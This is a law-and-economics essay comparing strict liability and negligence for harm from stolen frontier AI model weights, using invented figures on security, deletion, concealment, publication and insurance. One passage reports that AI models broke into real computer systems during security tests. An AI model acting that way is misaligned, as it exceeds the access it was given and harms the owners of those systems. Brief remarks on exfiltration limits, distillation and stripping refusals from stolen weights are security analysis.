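The claim that a developer cannot stop a top-tier state can mean three different things, and liability has a different effect under each. The strongest version is that no amount of spending works. RAND's judgement supports something close to this for a developer deciding what to do this year, at least if the model is connected to the internet. RAND cites successful attacks on organisations that took security very seriously, including US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. If no spending works, strict liability in the short run only raises the cost of training and keeping models.

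The claim that security cannot stop a state attacker is much weaker over several years. If the estimate that reaching SL5 takes five years was roughly right, a developer that began the work in 2024 could have reached it around 2029. Strict liability, unlike negligence, gives a company a reason to start this work early, as it does for other research into precautions.

Anthropic's published safety roadmap shows roughly how quickly a well-funded company moves when it is under no such charge. The company planned to finish the first stage of a research project on extreme security by 15 May 2026, but postponed the deadline to 30 September to work first on many ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security,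 had begun using some of the controls, and planned to run models for users in isolated environments in the near future. It had not focused on physical security to the same standard. Its forecasts had changed considerably in five months, though a prototype is far from SL5.

### Whether the state has to help

A more moderate claim is that spending works only with the government's help. Rosen argues that companies need specialist expertise and classified threat assessments. A company can hire former intelligence officers, but it can't buy the classified information that intelligence agencies hold about their rivals' methods.

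Liability falls on the developer, which controls only some of the precautions against a state attacker. This gives the developer a reason to ask the government for help and to accept unwelcome conditions, such as government vetting of its researchers. The government has no direct reason to help, because it does not pay the damages. Under negligence, a court could hardly blame a developer for lacking secrets that nobody would share with it, though it could blame one that had refused an offer of help.

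Some of the missing research would also benefit every developer. If one company paid to develop a device that held weights securely, its rivals could probably buy or imitate it. A strictly liable developer would weigh the cost of the research against its own expected savings and ignore its rivals', so liability might lead to too little research even where it led to some.

### When security means doing less research

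The remaining version of the premise is that spending can stop a state attacker but slows research. Rosen expects the measures she recommends to slow research, and companies have already accepted some slowdown. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had put important technology on offline computers and required permission for outside internet connections. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only approved staff could discuss the project in shared offices. Most of Anthropic's work on its prototype has gone into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity.

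This version blurs the line between care and activity. Spending on guards is plainly care. But a developer that connects a dangerous model to the internet for only half the year has both taken a precaution and halved the activity that creates much of the risk. Reducing the number of people who can work with the weights, or the number of experiments they can run, is also both a precaution and a reduction in activity.

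Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether isolating the weights is labeled a question of care, because the developer takes any step that saves it more than it costs. Under negligence, a court can treat isolation as a question of care, as it can smaller decisions about keeping weights. But finding that the developer should have isolated the weights could mean finding that it should have closed a profitable service, and a judge who recognized this might hesitate.

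A variation on the invented example shows how the two decisions interact. Suppose that isolating a model lowers the state's yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%, and the only cost is a share of the model's value, lost through slower research and fewer customers. The developer still spends $0.5bn on stopping criminals and is strictly liable.

| Developer's expected gain in the first year (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
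|---|---|---|
| Connected, with $10bn of expected damages | $19.5bn | −$2.5bn |
| Isolated, if isolation costs 20% of the model's value | $21.5bn | $3.9bn |
| Isolated, if isolation costs 40% of the model's value | $15.5bn | $2.3bn |

If isolation costs a fifth of a model's value, the developer isolates both models. Strict liability then leads B's developer to isolate B instead of shutting it down, so it looks more like an incentive to take care than a tax. If isolation costs two-fifths, the developer isolates B but keeps A connected and expects to pay $10bn a year in liability. Isolation prevents $8bn of expected harm for either model, but at two-fifths it costs $3.2bn for B and $12bn for A.

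Precautions that take a share of a model's value therefore tend to leave the most valuable models exposed, and those are probably the ones a state most wants. A court applying the economic test of due care would also require isolation for B but not for A, provided it knew how much research each developer would lose, but only the developer is likely to have good information about that.

### Small gains and delay

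Spending may also lower the chance of theft without stopping it. In the invented example, each percentage point off the yearly chance of theft is worth $1bn a year, so the further $2bn of security, which lowers the chance by half a point, is not worth buying as a whole. But it would consist of many separate measures. If one of them cost $0.2bn and lowered the chance by 0.3 points, it would prevent $0.3bn of expected harm, and a strictly liable developer would buy only that measure.

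Whether a precaution is affordable depends as much on the harm a theft would cause as on how well the defences work. If a theft caused more than $400bn of harm, cutting its probability by half a percentage point would be worth more than $2bn, and due care would require the whole package.

Because a state can use any route left open, security may not follow the pattern that Shavell assumes, in which each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. Most of the benefit may come from the last few dollars, after the earlier ones have achieved almost nothing. Suppose, again varying the invented example, that a complete programme costing $7bn a year lowered the state's chance to 2%, while any half-finished version left it close to 10%. The full programme would be worth buying because it would prevent $8bn of expected harm. A court that examined the measures one at a time might find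 that none of them was worth its price. A strictly liable developer would consider the whole programme and buy it for A, gaining $20.5bn instead of $19.5bn, but would still not build B.

Security can also delay a theft that it cannot prevent. Because frontier models fill terabytes of storage, RAND recommends and Anthropic uses limits on how fast data can leave a protected system. A two-terabyte file leaving at one megabyte a second would take 23 days, giving defenders more time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others said they would badly disrupt legitimate work and achieve little.

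Paying to delay a theft is worthwhile if the theft would do less harm later. Daily Sabah reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency described unspecified discoveries by AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. It also reports that leading companies were urging a rapid move to stronger methods. If a state steals a model that can break today's encryption after banks and ministries have replaced it, the theft does less harm, but the model could still expose old secrets encrypted with the earlier methods. According to the Free Press Journal, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can.

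Counting delay can change the calculation substantially. In the invented example, suppose the further $2bn still lowered the yearly chance of theft only to 9.5%, but also postponed any successful theft by a year, by which time it would cause $40bn of harm. Expected harm would fall from $10bn to $3.8bn, and spending the $2bn would easily count as due care. The spending would be just worthwhile even if the delay reduced the harm only to $84bn. Delay is worth less if a stolen model becomes more dangerous with time.

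### The chance of theft is a judgement

All these calculations depend on the probability that a top-tier state would succeed, which nobody can measure well. In 2024, RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. The press reports it cites describe models from Meta and the French company Mistral appearing online. Two leaks, neither of them a secret theft by a foreign intelligence service, can't support an estimate of that probability.

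The small number isn't very reassuring either. Advanced attackers usually stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the public never learned of the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about. A state that had copied a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

RAND's scores do not convert into a yearly chance of theft. They estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely a single operation is to carry out one kind of attack against an average technology company with basic security. A frontier developer is better protected than that, and a state may try repeatedly. The experts also agreed least about the most capable attackers, where the estimate matters most for liability.

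Outsiders have little information for judging a particular company's security. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect its weights but withholds caveats on six of them and does not identify which six. Withholding them makes sense if attackers read the report, but injured people and insurers have to guess at the company's weak points until a lawsuit forces disclosure.

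Experts disagree so widely that the effect of strict liability depends on which of them are right. If SL3 stops every attacker, state or criminal, as some of RAND's experts thought, and the $0.5bn in the invented example buys SL3, a careful developer expects to pay no damages for theft. If no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, the same developer expects to pay the full $10bn a year in damages.

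## Which decisions about training and keeping a model would change

A strictly liable developer can still lower the damages it expects to pay by changing what it keeps, even when more security would achieve little. Judge Richard Posner wrote in *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (7th Cir. 1990), a case about a chemical spill at a railyard near Chicago, that strict liability gives people a reason to move, change or reduce an activity when more care would be futile. The court declined to impose strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. Theft by a state attacker that gets past all reasonable care fits Posner's description better, but what a developer would change depends on what counts as the "activity" for a model.

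### One copy is enough

A taxi firm's activity is measured in miles driven, because every mile brings another chance of hitting someone. The risk from stolen model weights depends instead on which models exist, how dangerous and exposed they are, and how long the developer keeps them. Adding a subscriber changes almost none of this, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and that copy is equally dangerous whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

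Strict liability for theft would therefore have little effect on prices or sales. In the taxi example, fares rise because each trip adds to expected accident costs, but in the invented example the developer's $10bn a year in expected damages does not depend on sales. Suppose it could sell model A to 10 million customers at $3,000 a year, bringing in $30bn, or to 14 million at $2,000, bringing in $28bn. Subtracting $10bn from each leaves the higher price $2bn ahead, so the developer charges $3,000 with or without liability. Prices would rise only if liability kept enough rival models off the market to weaken competition.

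Weights also carry this risk when nobody outside the company uses them. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff made heavy use of Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. The company said it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic considered Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which it offers only by invitation. A thief looking for the company's strongest weights might therefore have targeted Model 2 instead of the models it was selling.

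For the same reason, holding back a release does not reduce the risk of theft. According to rud.is, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release until it had finished the safeguards for Fable 5, the public version. Fable 5 has the same weights, with broader filters that block dangerous requests. Those filters protect against misuse by customers, but a thief who copied either model's files would get the same weights without the filters.

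The number of customers matters more for distillation, another kind of copying, in which a customer collects a model's answers and trains a rival model on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese companies it accused of copying its models. According to rud.is, Anthropic's test for a successful distillation attack includes whether the attacker has collected roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. The risk of distillation grows with access, but distillation produces an imitation of the model, so a rule about stolen weights would not cover it.

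### Whether and when to train

In the invented example, strict liability stops the developer from building model B. A new liability law would change the next generation of models more than the current one, because developers have already spent the money to train current models. Suppose, as a variation, that B's $8bn is what remains after $5bn of training costs. A developer that has not yet trained B won't start, because the $8bn is less than the $10.5bn of security and expected damages. A developer that has already trained B when the law takes effect cannot recover the $5bn, so it compares $13bn with the same $10.5bn and keeps the model.

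The charge also varies by model, and is almost zero for a model that a thief could do little harm with. Ten similar models on the same network add little to the expected harm from the best one alone, because a thief who gets one can probably get the rest. Expected damages rise mainly when a developer trains the first model with a new dangerous ability. Anthropic said the improvement from Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If so, training Mythos Preview probably added more to the expected harm than training Model 2 did, though neither was on general sale.

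A developer can also wait. Suppose that in a year's time a new defence, costing the further $2bn a year, will lower the state's chance of theft to 4%. B would then gain its developer $1.5bn in its first year instead of losing $2.5bn, so the developer would train B later, provided B is still worth more than $6.5bn. Waiting would also raise A's first-year gain from $19.5bn to $23.5bn if A kept its full value. But if launching a year late reduced that value by more than $4bn, which one strong rival model could easily do, the developer would train A now. Strict liability therefore delays the less valuable models most, and some of that work may move to other developers.

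Whether a better defence becomes available depends partly on who looks for it. In *Strict Liability and Negligence with Search for Precautionary Measures*, Baumann and Friehe (2021) modelled people who know a basic precaution but must pay to find out whether a better one exists. Strict liability led to lower total costs than negligence when a better precaution was moderately likely to exist and expensive to find, which they thought typical of new and complex activities. Negligence did better when a better precaution was very likely or very unlikely to exist. The argument that strict liability encourages security research is therefore strong if SL5 is difficult but achievable, and weak if nothing will ever stop a top-tier state.

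Strict liability for theft could also push developers to shorten safety testing. A model can already be stolen when training ends, but it earns no revenue until release. Each month of testing would cost the developer in the example about $0.8bn in expected damages. The developer could avoid most of this cost by testing the model on an isolated network, which is easier before the model has customers. If isolation lowered the state's yearly chance of stealing the model to 2%, as in the earlier variation, a month of testing would cost less than $0.2bn.

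### Removing dangerous capabilities

A developer can also train a less dangerous model. Suppose that leaving out certain abilities would cut the harm a theft would cause from $100bn to $40bn. Model A's developer would save $6bn a year in expected damages, so it would leave out those abilities if doing so reduced A's value by less than $6bn. B's developer, which would otherwise not build B, would build the safer version if it was worth more than $4.5bn, the combined cost of security and the remaining expected damages.

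The change has to be in the weights themselves, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Liability for theft therefore gives a developer no reason to refuse customers, since refusing them doesn't make a stolen copy less dangerous. By contrast, Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability for misuse would lead a developer to stop its model from writing code that someone could use maliciously, even when the user was probably innocent.

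A developer may lose little by leaving out some dangerous abilities, since few customers need help designing a new pathogen. Hacking skills are harder to leave out because they are also useful to programmers. Ramakrishnan describes a range from carrying out a long cyberattack alone, through finding flaws in sophisticated code, to finding flaws in simple code. He thinks these abilities differ only in how much risk they carry, and uses this to argue against applying strict liability only to "abnormally dangerous" capabilities. A developer deciding what to leave out would have the same trouble drawing a line. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* connects the alarm over encryption to models' skill at complex mathematics. A developer could hardly remove codebreaking ability without making its model worse at mathematics generally.

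### Sites, staff and outside copies

Every data centre, employee and partner with access to the weights gives a thief another way in. According to rud.is, Anthropic restricts where in the cloud staff can store weights and requires two people to approve access to them. Strict liability would give a developer a reason to keep fewer copies as well.

The number of customers matters because serving many more may require another site. Suppose that using a second cloud provider would earn model A's developer another $2bn a year but raise the state's chance of theft from 10% to 13%. Under strict liability, the developer turns the provider down, because its expected damages would rise by $3bn. Under negligence, it signs the contract unless it expects a court to find that careless.

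Developers sometimes have good reasons to share copies of a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives an outside group a copy of a model too dangerous to release, for testing, without vetting the group properly. An insider there steals the copy and does harm with it. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law covers this case. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm even if it had vetted the group thoroughly, so it would want to share fewer copies.

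Independent testing could continue without a second copy of the weights if the testers came to the developer. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems.

### Deleting old models

A model can stay dangerous after it stops making much money. In the invented example, model A is worth $30bn in its first year but only $4bn in its second, when newer models have overtaken it.

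The second year adds slightly less expected harm than the first, because a state that already has the weights gains nothing by stealing them again. The chance that the state fails in the first year and succeeds in the second is 90% of 10%, or 9%, so keeping A for a second year adds $9bn of expected harm.

| Model A (invented figures, seen from the start) | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
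| Value before security and damages | $30bn | $4bn |
| Chance that a state first steals the weights that year | 10% | 9% |
| Added expected harm | $10bn | $9bn |
| Developer's gain under negligence, after $0.5bn of security | $29.5bn | $3.5bn |
| Developer's gain under strict liability | $19.5bn | −$5.5bn |

Under negligence, the developer keeps model A for the second year. Under strict liability, it deletes A when the first year ends. Deletion is also better for society in this case, unless it would cost other people more than $5.5bn. Strict liability produces this result without requiring a court to decide how long a company should keep a model.

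The developer might want to keep one copy offline, for research or in case an old customer needs it. If isolation lowers the state's yearly chance of stealing it to 2%, that copy still adds $1.8bn of expected harm in the second year, so keeping it makes sense only if it is worth at least that much to the developer. Forgotten copies are a bigger problem, because deleting the main files achieves little if a backup remains on a cloud provider's servers. Strict liability therefore also gives the developer a reason to keep track of every copy.

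The case for deleting a model weakens if the model becomes less dangerous with age. Defenders may have fixed the software flaws it can find, and the state may have built a model as good. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, who predicted in summer 2026 that China would have a model like Mythos by early 2027. If a theft of model A in its second year would cause less than about $39bn of harm, the developer would keep the model even under strict liability.

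Deletion also cannot undo a theft, so knowing that a state had its weights would give a developer no reason to delete them.

### Hiding a theft, or not looking for one

All these figures assume that victims can prove the theft and trace their injuries to the stolen copy. But the developer may be the only party, apart from the thief, able to discover that someone has copied the weights. If it does, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it.

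Ramakrishnan describes this as a general problem with liability. A company that investigates the dangers of its product can point to the investigation as proof of care. But the records may also help plaintiffs prove that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Switching between strict liability and negligence doesn't solve this, because evidence about causation is more damaging under strict liability and evidence about fault is more damaging under negligence. He finds this especially worrying for AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks.

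The problem is worse for theft because a developer that reports a theft quickly can reduce the harm by giving hospitals and banks time to strengthen their defences. Suppose, in the invented example, prompt notice would reduce the harm from $100bn to $80bn, and victims would have only a 30% chance of winning damages if the developer kept quiet.

| Developer's response to a theft (invented figures) | Harm to others | Developer's expected damages |
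|---|---|---|
| Reports it and pays in full | $80bn | $80bn |
| Keeps quiet | $100bn | $30bn |
| Reports it and pays 35% of the harm | $80bn | $28bn |

With full damages the developer keeps quiet, which also undermines their effect on training. A developer that expects to keep quiet faces $3bn a year in expected damages instead of $10bn, so it builds model B and expects to gain $4.5bn.

Lower damages for prompt notice would correct the first problem. At 35% of full damages, the developer does slightly better by reporting the theft, and the public is spared $20bn of harm. The discount does not restore the incentive to leave B unbuilt, because expected damages are then only $2.8bn a year. But the developer could already have reduced them to $3bn by keeping quiet, so the discount reduces deterrence very little. It is harder to justify if victims could usually learn of the theft without the developer's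 help, for example from an intelligence agency that had seen the stolen copy in use.

The more obvious remedy is to punish concealment. If only three in ten claims would succeed, the standard economic advice is to multiply damages, here to about $333bn, so that the developer expects to pay for the whole harm. Several economists have argued against this when injurers can spend money to avoid liability. Higher damages give the injurer more reason to take care but also more reason to hide. Friehe's *On Avoidance Activities After Accidents* (2010) shows that damages above the harm done can leave society worse off. *Economics of Liability Precaution versus Avoidance* (2018) concludes that under strict liability the expected payment should be lower than the harm.

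The same paper finds that only negligence is efficient in these conditions, and *Precaution v. avoidance* finds negligence superior when injurers can invest in both care and avoidance. A careful injurer owes nothing under negligence, so it has less to hide. These are strong arguments against strict liability for theft, although they concern the choice between care and avoidance. The main argument for strict liability here is that it discourages developers from keeping dangerous weights. How much of that effect would remain depends on how easily a developer could hide a theft.

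One case suggests that a company may keep a breach quiet even without strict liability. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish summary of a New York Times report, says that a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their models. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because the forum contained no customer data. The hacker took no weights, and the account does not mention fear of lawsuits.

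In July 2026, Anthropic publicly reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Gallagher and colleagues report that the break-ins dated back as far as April, and that Anthropic discovered them only when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that a mainstream cybersecurity company could face lawsuits over such mistakes. Anthropic reported them anyway, but the sums at stake were probably tiny compared with the harm from stolen weights.

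Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said Anthropic found the break-ins "because they started looking for them". A developer that wants to avoid finding a theft can keep fewer logs or put off an audit without lying to anyone. Records can also be missing by accident. According to rud.is, a setting that left Anthropic's data-labelling contractors without filters for biological misuse for eleven months also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but a plaintiff would have had little to examine.

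A discount for prompt notice does not help if a company never looks for harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or that did not hire competent independent investigators to check periodically for such risks. The second test seems easier to enforce, because a court can see whether a company hired investigators. Friehe's warning about excessive damages applies less here, because a developer can avoid the penalty by hiring them. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability alone would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

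### Publishing the weights instead

A developer can also avoid liability for theft by publishing the weights. Whether this benefits the developer depends on how the law treats publication. If a statute imposed strict liability for harm done with stolen weights but required proof of negligence for harm done with published ones, a developer might publish a model that it would otherwise have guarded or never trained.

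Under strict liability, model B loses $2.5bn if the developer guards it. Suppose that publishing B would earn the developer $3bn by attracting customers to its other products, and that victims would have a 2% chance of proving both that publication was careless and that B caused their injuries. The developer would expect to pay $2bn in damages and gain $1bn, so it would publish. The state would then get the weights for certain, and the expected harm would rise from $10bn to $100bn, plus any harm from others who misused them. Model A's developer might also publish A at the end of its first year instead of deleting it, if the goodwill was worth more than the expected damages.

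The 2% is an invented figure, and a real developer might expect a higher one. Publication is a deliberate choice, everyone knows who made it, and a jury could easily find it careless if the model was very dangerous. Even a 4% chance of paying $100bn would make publishing B a bad decision.

Products liability would not reliably make up the difference. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly doesn't apply when a developer publishes a model without a commercial motive, and he considers it arguable when the developer publishes to gain a commercial advantage.

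The simplest correction is to make a strict liability rule cover harm from any copy of the weights, whether stolen or published by the developer. Publication would still have an advantage for the developer, which would have no logs that could connect an attack to a published copy, just as it has none for a stolen one. Ramakrishnan notes that this can encourage the riskier form of release under either liability rule. Under negligence, though, the developer also has to consider that a court may find its choice of release careless, a deterrent that strict liability removes.

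Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof when a class of victims could not identify who had harmed them. In lawsuits over the drug DES, some courts let plaintiffs recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Something similar might work for published models, but measuring shares among free downloads would be difficult.

A rule covering every copy would also discourage developers from publishing models when publication would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan argues that publishing a model with strong hacking skills may sometimes help defenders more than attackers, and that it allows independent safety research. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting strict liability to models above some level of danger, but it would then have to draw a line between capabilities, which Ramakrishnan thinks is very hard.

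## How much of the charge a developer would feel

In the invented example, strict liability costs a careful developer $10bn a year for each dangerous model, but only if every claim succeeds and the developer can pay $100bn. A developer that doubts either of these expects to pay less. Its expected yearly payment is:

p × q × min(h, y)

Here p is the yearly chance of theft, q is the chance that the injured win their claims, h is the harm, and y is the developer's assets. The last term is the smaller of h and y.

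If the developer has $40bn in assets and the victims have a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected payment is 10% × 50% × $40bn, or $2bn a year. It then builds model B after all.

| Strict liability after $0.5bn of security (invented figures) | Expected payment | Developer's gain from model B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims succeed, developer can pay $100bn | $10bn | −$2.5bn |
| All claims succeed, developer has $40bn | $4bn | $3.5bn |
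| Half of claims succeed, developer can pay $100bn | $5bn | $2.5bn |
| Half of claims succeed, developer has $40bn | $2bn | $5.5bn |

Either shortfall alone makes B profitable. The developer would choose not to build B only if it expected each theft to cost it more than $75bn on average.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In Shavell's business example, an electricity company with $100m of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only its $100m.

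The company may also spend too little on making the plant safe. In the invented example, the developer with $40bn still buys the $0.5bn of security against criminals, because that saves it $4bn a year in expected damages. But the $7bn programme that would lower the state's chance of theft to 2% now saves it only $1.6bn, so it no longer buys the programme even for model A. It also has no reason to leave out dangerous abilities if that would cut the harm from $100bn to $40bn, because a successful claim would take everything it has in both cases.

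Investors value the leading developers at far more than $40bn, so a harm of $100bn might not bankrupt them. But those valuations depend on expected future profits, and a disaster traced to a developer's model would reduce those profits just as the claims arrived. Secured lenders would also collect before the injured did.

The harm could also be much larger. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the host valued a life at about $10m, the figure US agencies use, although Weil noted that courts tend to award less. At $10m per death, 10,000 deaths would come to $100bn and a million deaths to $10tn, which no AI developer could pay.

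A developer can also make itself judgment-proof by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties that have assets and can control the injurer, such as a parent company. For AI developers, these parties might include a large investor with a say in which models the company trains.

### Negligence near insolvency

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem as an argument against strict liability. He imagines a developer worth less than $1tn that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1tn in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5tn. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because it would lose everything in either disaster. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable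 care, and so a better chance of surviving.

A second illustration, in a footnote, has enough figures to test. The possible harm is $200bn, and a developer with $5bn chooses among three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
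| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

Under strict liability, a developer buys the basic regime, although the comprehensive one costs society least. Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime, depending on how closely the court's idea of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. The figures support this for the advanced regime. If the court requires that regime, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50m, which is less than the $60m it expects to pay with the basic regime.

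These figures don't support him on the comprehensive regime. If the court requires that regime, a developer must spend $200m to escape liability. One that cares only about expected costs will stay with the basic regime and risk bankruptcy unless it has at least $30bn of assets. Under strict liability, the threshold is $37.5bn. Shavell proved the general result that injurers with too few assets are careless under either rule, but negligence leads them to take due care at a lower level of assets.

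Ramakrishnan adds that the liability rule affects who makes decisions inside a company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the firm's leaders that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the counsel loses that argument, and more of the decisions pass to businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about the risk.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, an economics article, reaches the opposite conclusion about care. Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, but the article finds that if care costs money instead, injurers take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that an injurer that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway, so spending it on precautions beforehand costs less than it seems to. He notes that the effect is small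 when accidents are unlikely. In the invented example, a state theft bankrupts the developer about once in 20 years, so each dollar of security costs it about 95 cents. The correction applies to model weights because security costs money, but it is too small to change the comparison much.

### What remains when no precaution works

Ramakrishnan's argument depends on there being a precaution that a court can require and a developer can take. In the invented example, no affordable precaution does much against a top-tier state, so a careful developer faces no charge for a state theft under negligence. Under strict liability it faces a charge of $2bn a year, a fifth of the expected harm. That is too little to stop B, but it stops models worth between $0.5bn and $2.5bn a year.

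Bankruptcy also weakens a reply Ramakrishnan could make, that a court might find it careless to keep such a model at all. Even if B's developer were certain that a court would find it careless and that every claim would succeed, it would expect to pay only $4bn a year, less than the $7.5bn a year it earns from B.

His argument would apply again if a defence appeared. Suppose one cost $3bn a year and lowered the state's chance of theft to 4%, so that due care required it. Under strict liability, a developer with $40bn that expected to lose every claim would not buy the defence, because it would save only $2.4bn a year in damages. Under negligence, buying it would end the developer's liability and save $4bn a year. For a company that cannot pay in full, negligence is therefore better at getting it to adopt an effective but expensive defence, and strict liability is better at discouraging weak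 projects when no such defence exists.

### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for harms too large for them to compensate. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, courts would add punitive damages for the much larger harm that the same conduct had risked. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a system with a 0.01% risk of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million risk of wiping out humanity. A court would multiply each probability by the size of the harm and spread the total across the cases in which plaintiffs can collect.

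In the invented example, a developer with $40bn cannot pay the last $60bn of the harm, so $6bn a year of expected harm goes uncharged even if every claim succeeds. If smaller incidents, in which a leaked or stolen model did $1bn of harm, happened on average once in five years, courts would have to add $30bn to the award for each one to make up the missing charge. If they happened once in 20 years, courts would have to add $120bn, three times what the developer has.

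The proposal therefore depends on frequent smaller incidents, and Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that it fails for disasters that give no warning. Theft by a state may well be such a disaster, because a state that wants to keep its copy secret won't reveal it by causing minor damage.

A second difficulty is a limit on punitive damages that Weil described in a comment on his own summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. They would be available only so far as the most cost-effective further steps against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. If no security measure does much against a top-tier state, the only steps that qualify are decisions such as deleting the model or never training it. Weil would presumably count these, since he wants liability to slow training, but he thinks courts judging negligence do not.

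Current law is also poorly suited to imposing such a charge. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which a careful developer has not shown, and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed the plaintiff's own loss. Weil found no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, and expects legislatures would have to act. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts' estimates would be inconsistent and give developers only vague guidance about what to fix. Developers might expect a more reliable return from hiring good lawyers than from improving safety.

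### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full liability insurance voluntarily. For the developer with $40bn, three-fifths of the premium on a $100bn policy would cover losses that the injured would otherwise bear. If the law requires the developer to buy the policy, the premium restores the part of the charge that its limited assets had removed. When every claim succeeds, a fair premium is $10bn a year, and the developer does not build B.

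Insurance does not make claims easier to prove. If only half of claims succeed, a fair premium is $5bn, and the developer builds B. Insurance adds little under negligence, because the insurer would not have to pay for thefts from a careful developer and so would charge that developer almost nothing. Insurance supports the charge on activity only under strict liability.

Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can reduce care if insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, because an insured company no longer risks its own assets and carelessness doesn't raise its premium. With weight theft, this mainly affects security against criminals, since little care against a top-tier state is worth paying for anyway. An insurer can also count models and copies more easily than it can judge how alert the staff are.

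Some companies may also be unable to afford the premium even though their project is worthwhile. A start-up planning model A would owe $10bn before the model had earned anything. Shavell finds that, partly for this reason, the best insurance requirement may be well below the full harm. A rule that only companies with large assets may carry on the activity has the same problem, because it would exclude some that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case.

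Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so a company could train a model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. The insurer would then estimate the risk instead of the developer. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points out that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. The developer that builds B because it thinks the state has a 2% chance of stealing the weights would not build it if its insurer charged for the correct 10%.

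### Trout's cap on liability

Trout, an independent researcher, proposes a liability regime modelled on the one for American nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be exclusive, so nobody else in the supply chain would owe damages. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance for it.

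Trout argues that limiting liability need not encourage recklessness, because a company's solvency already limits what it can pay. A cap well above what the company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would charge it more than unlimited liability without insurance. Suppose, changing the invented example, that a theft would cause $1tn of harm. With unlimited liability and no insurance, a developer with $40bn expects to pay $4bn a year if every claim succeeds. With a cap of $200bn and full insurance, it pays an annual premium of $20bn.

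Trout's reason for capping liability is close to the argument that liability works as a tax. He writes that spending on safety against rare, extreme losses probably responds little to higher stakes, so a cap "much greater than e.g. $200B" is unlikely to produce more care, "but simply lower activity levels". The $200bn is an example, and he gives no calculation for it. He also sees lower activity as a drawback, because frontier AI may bring large benefits to people who do not pay for it.

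Whether a liability cap does more harm than good depends on the model. In the $1tn variation, a $200bn cap leaves A's developer with a gain of $9.5bn, so it builds A, although the expected harm from a state theft is $100bn a year. The cap is justified only if A brings other people benefits worth at least $70.5bn a year. Trout's reasoning is stronger when applied to how much care developers take. If no affordable security stops a top-tier state, raising the cap from $200bn to $1tn might pay for a few more measures but would mainly discourage training.

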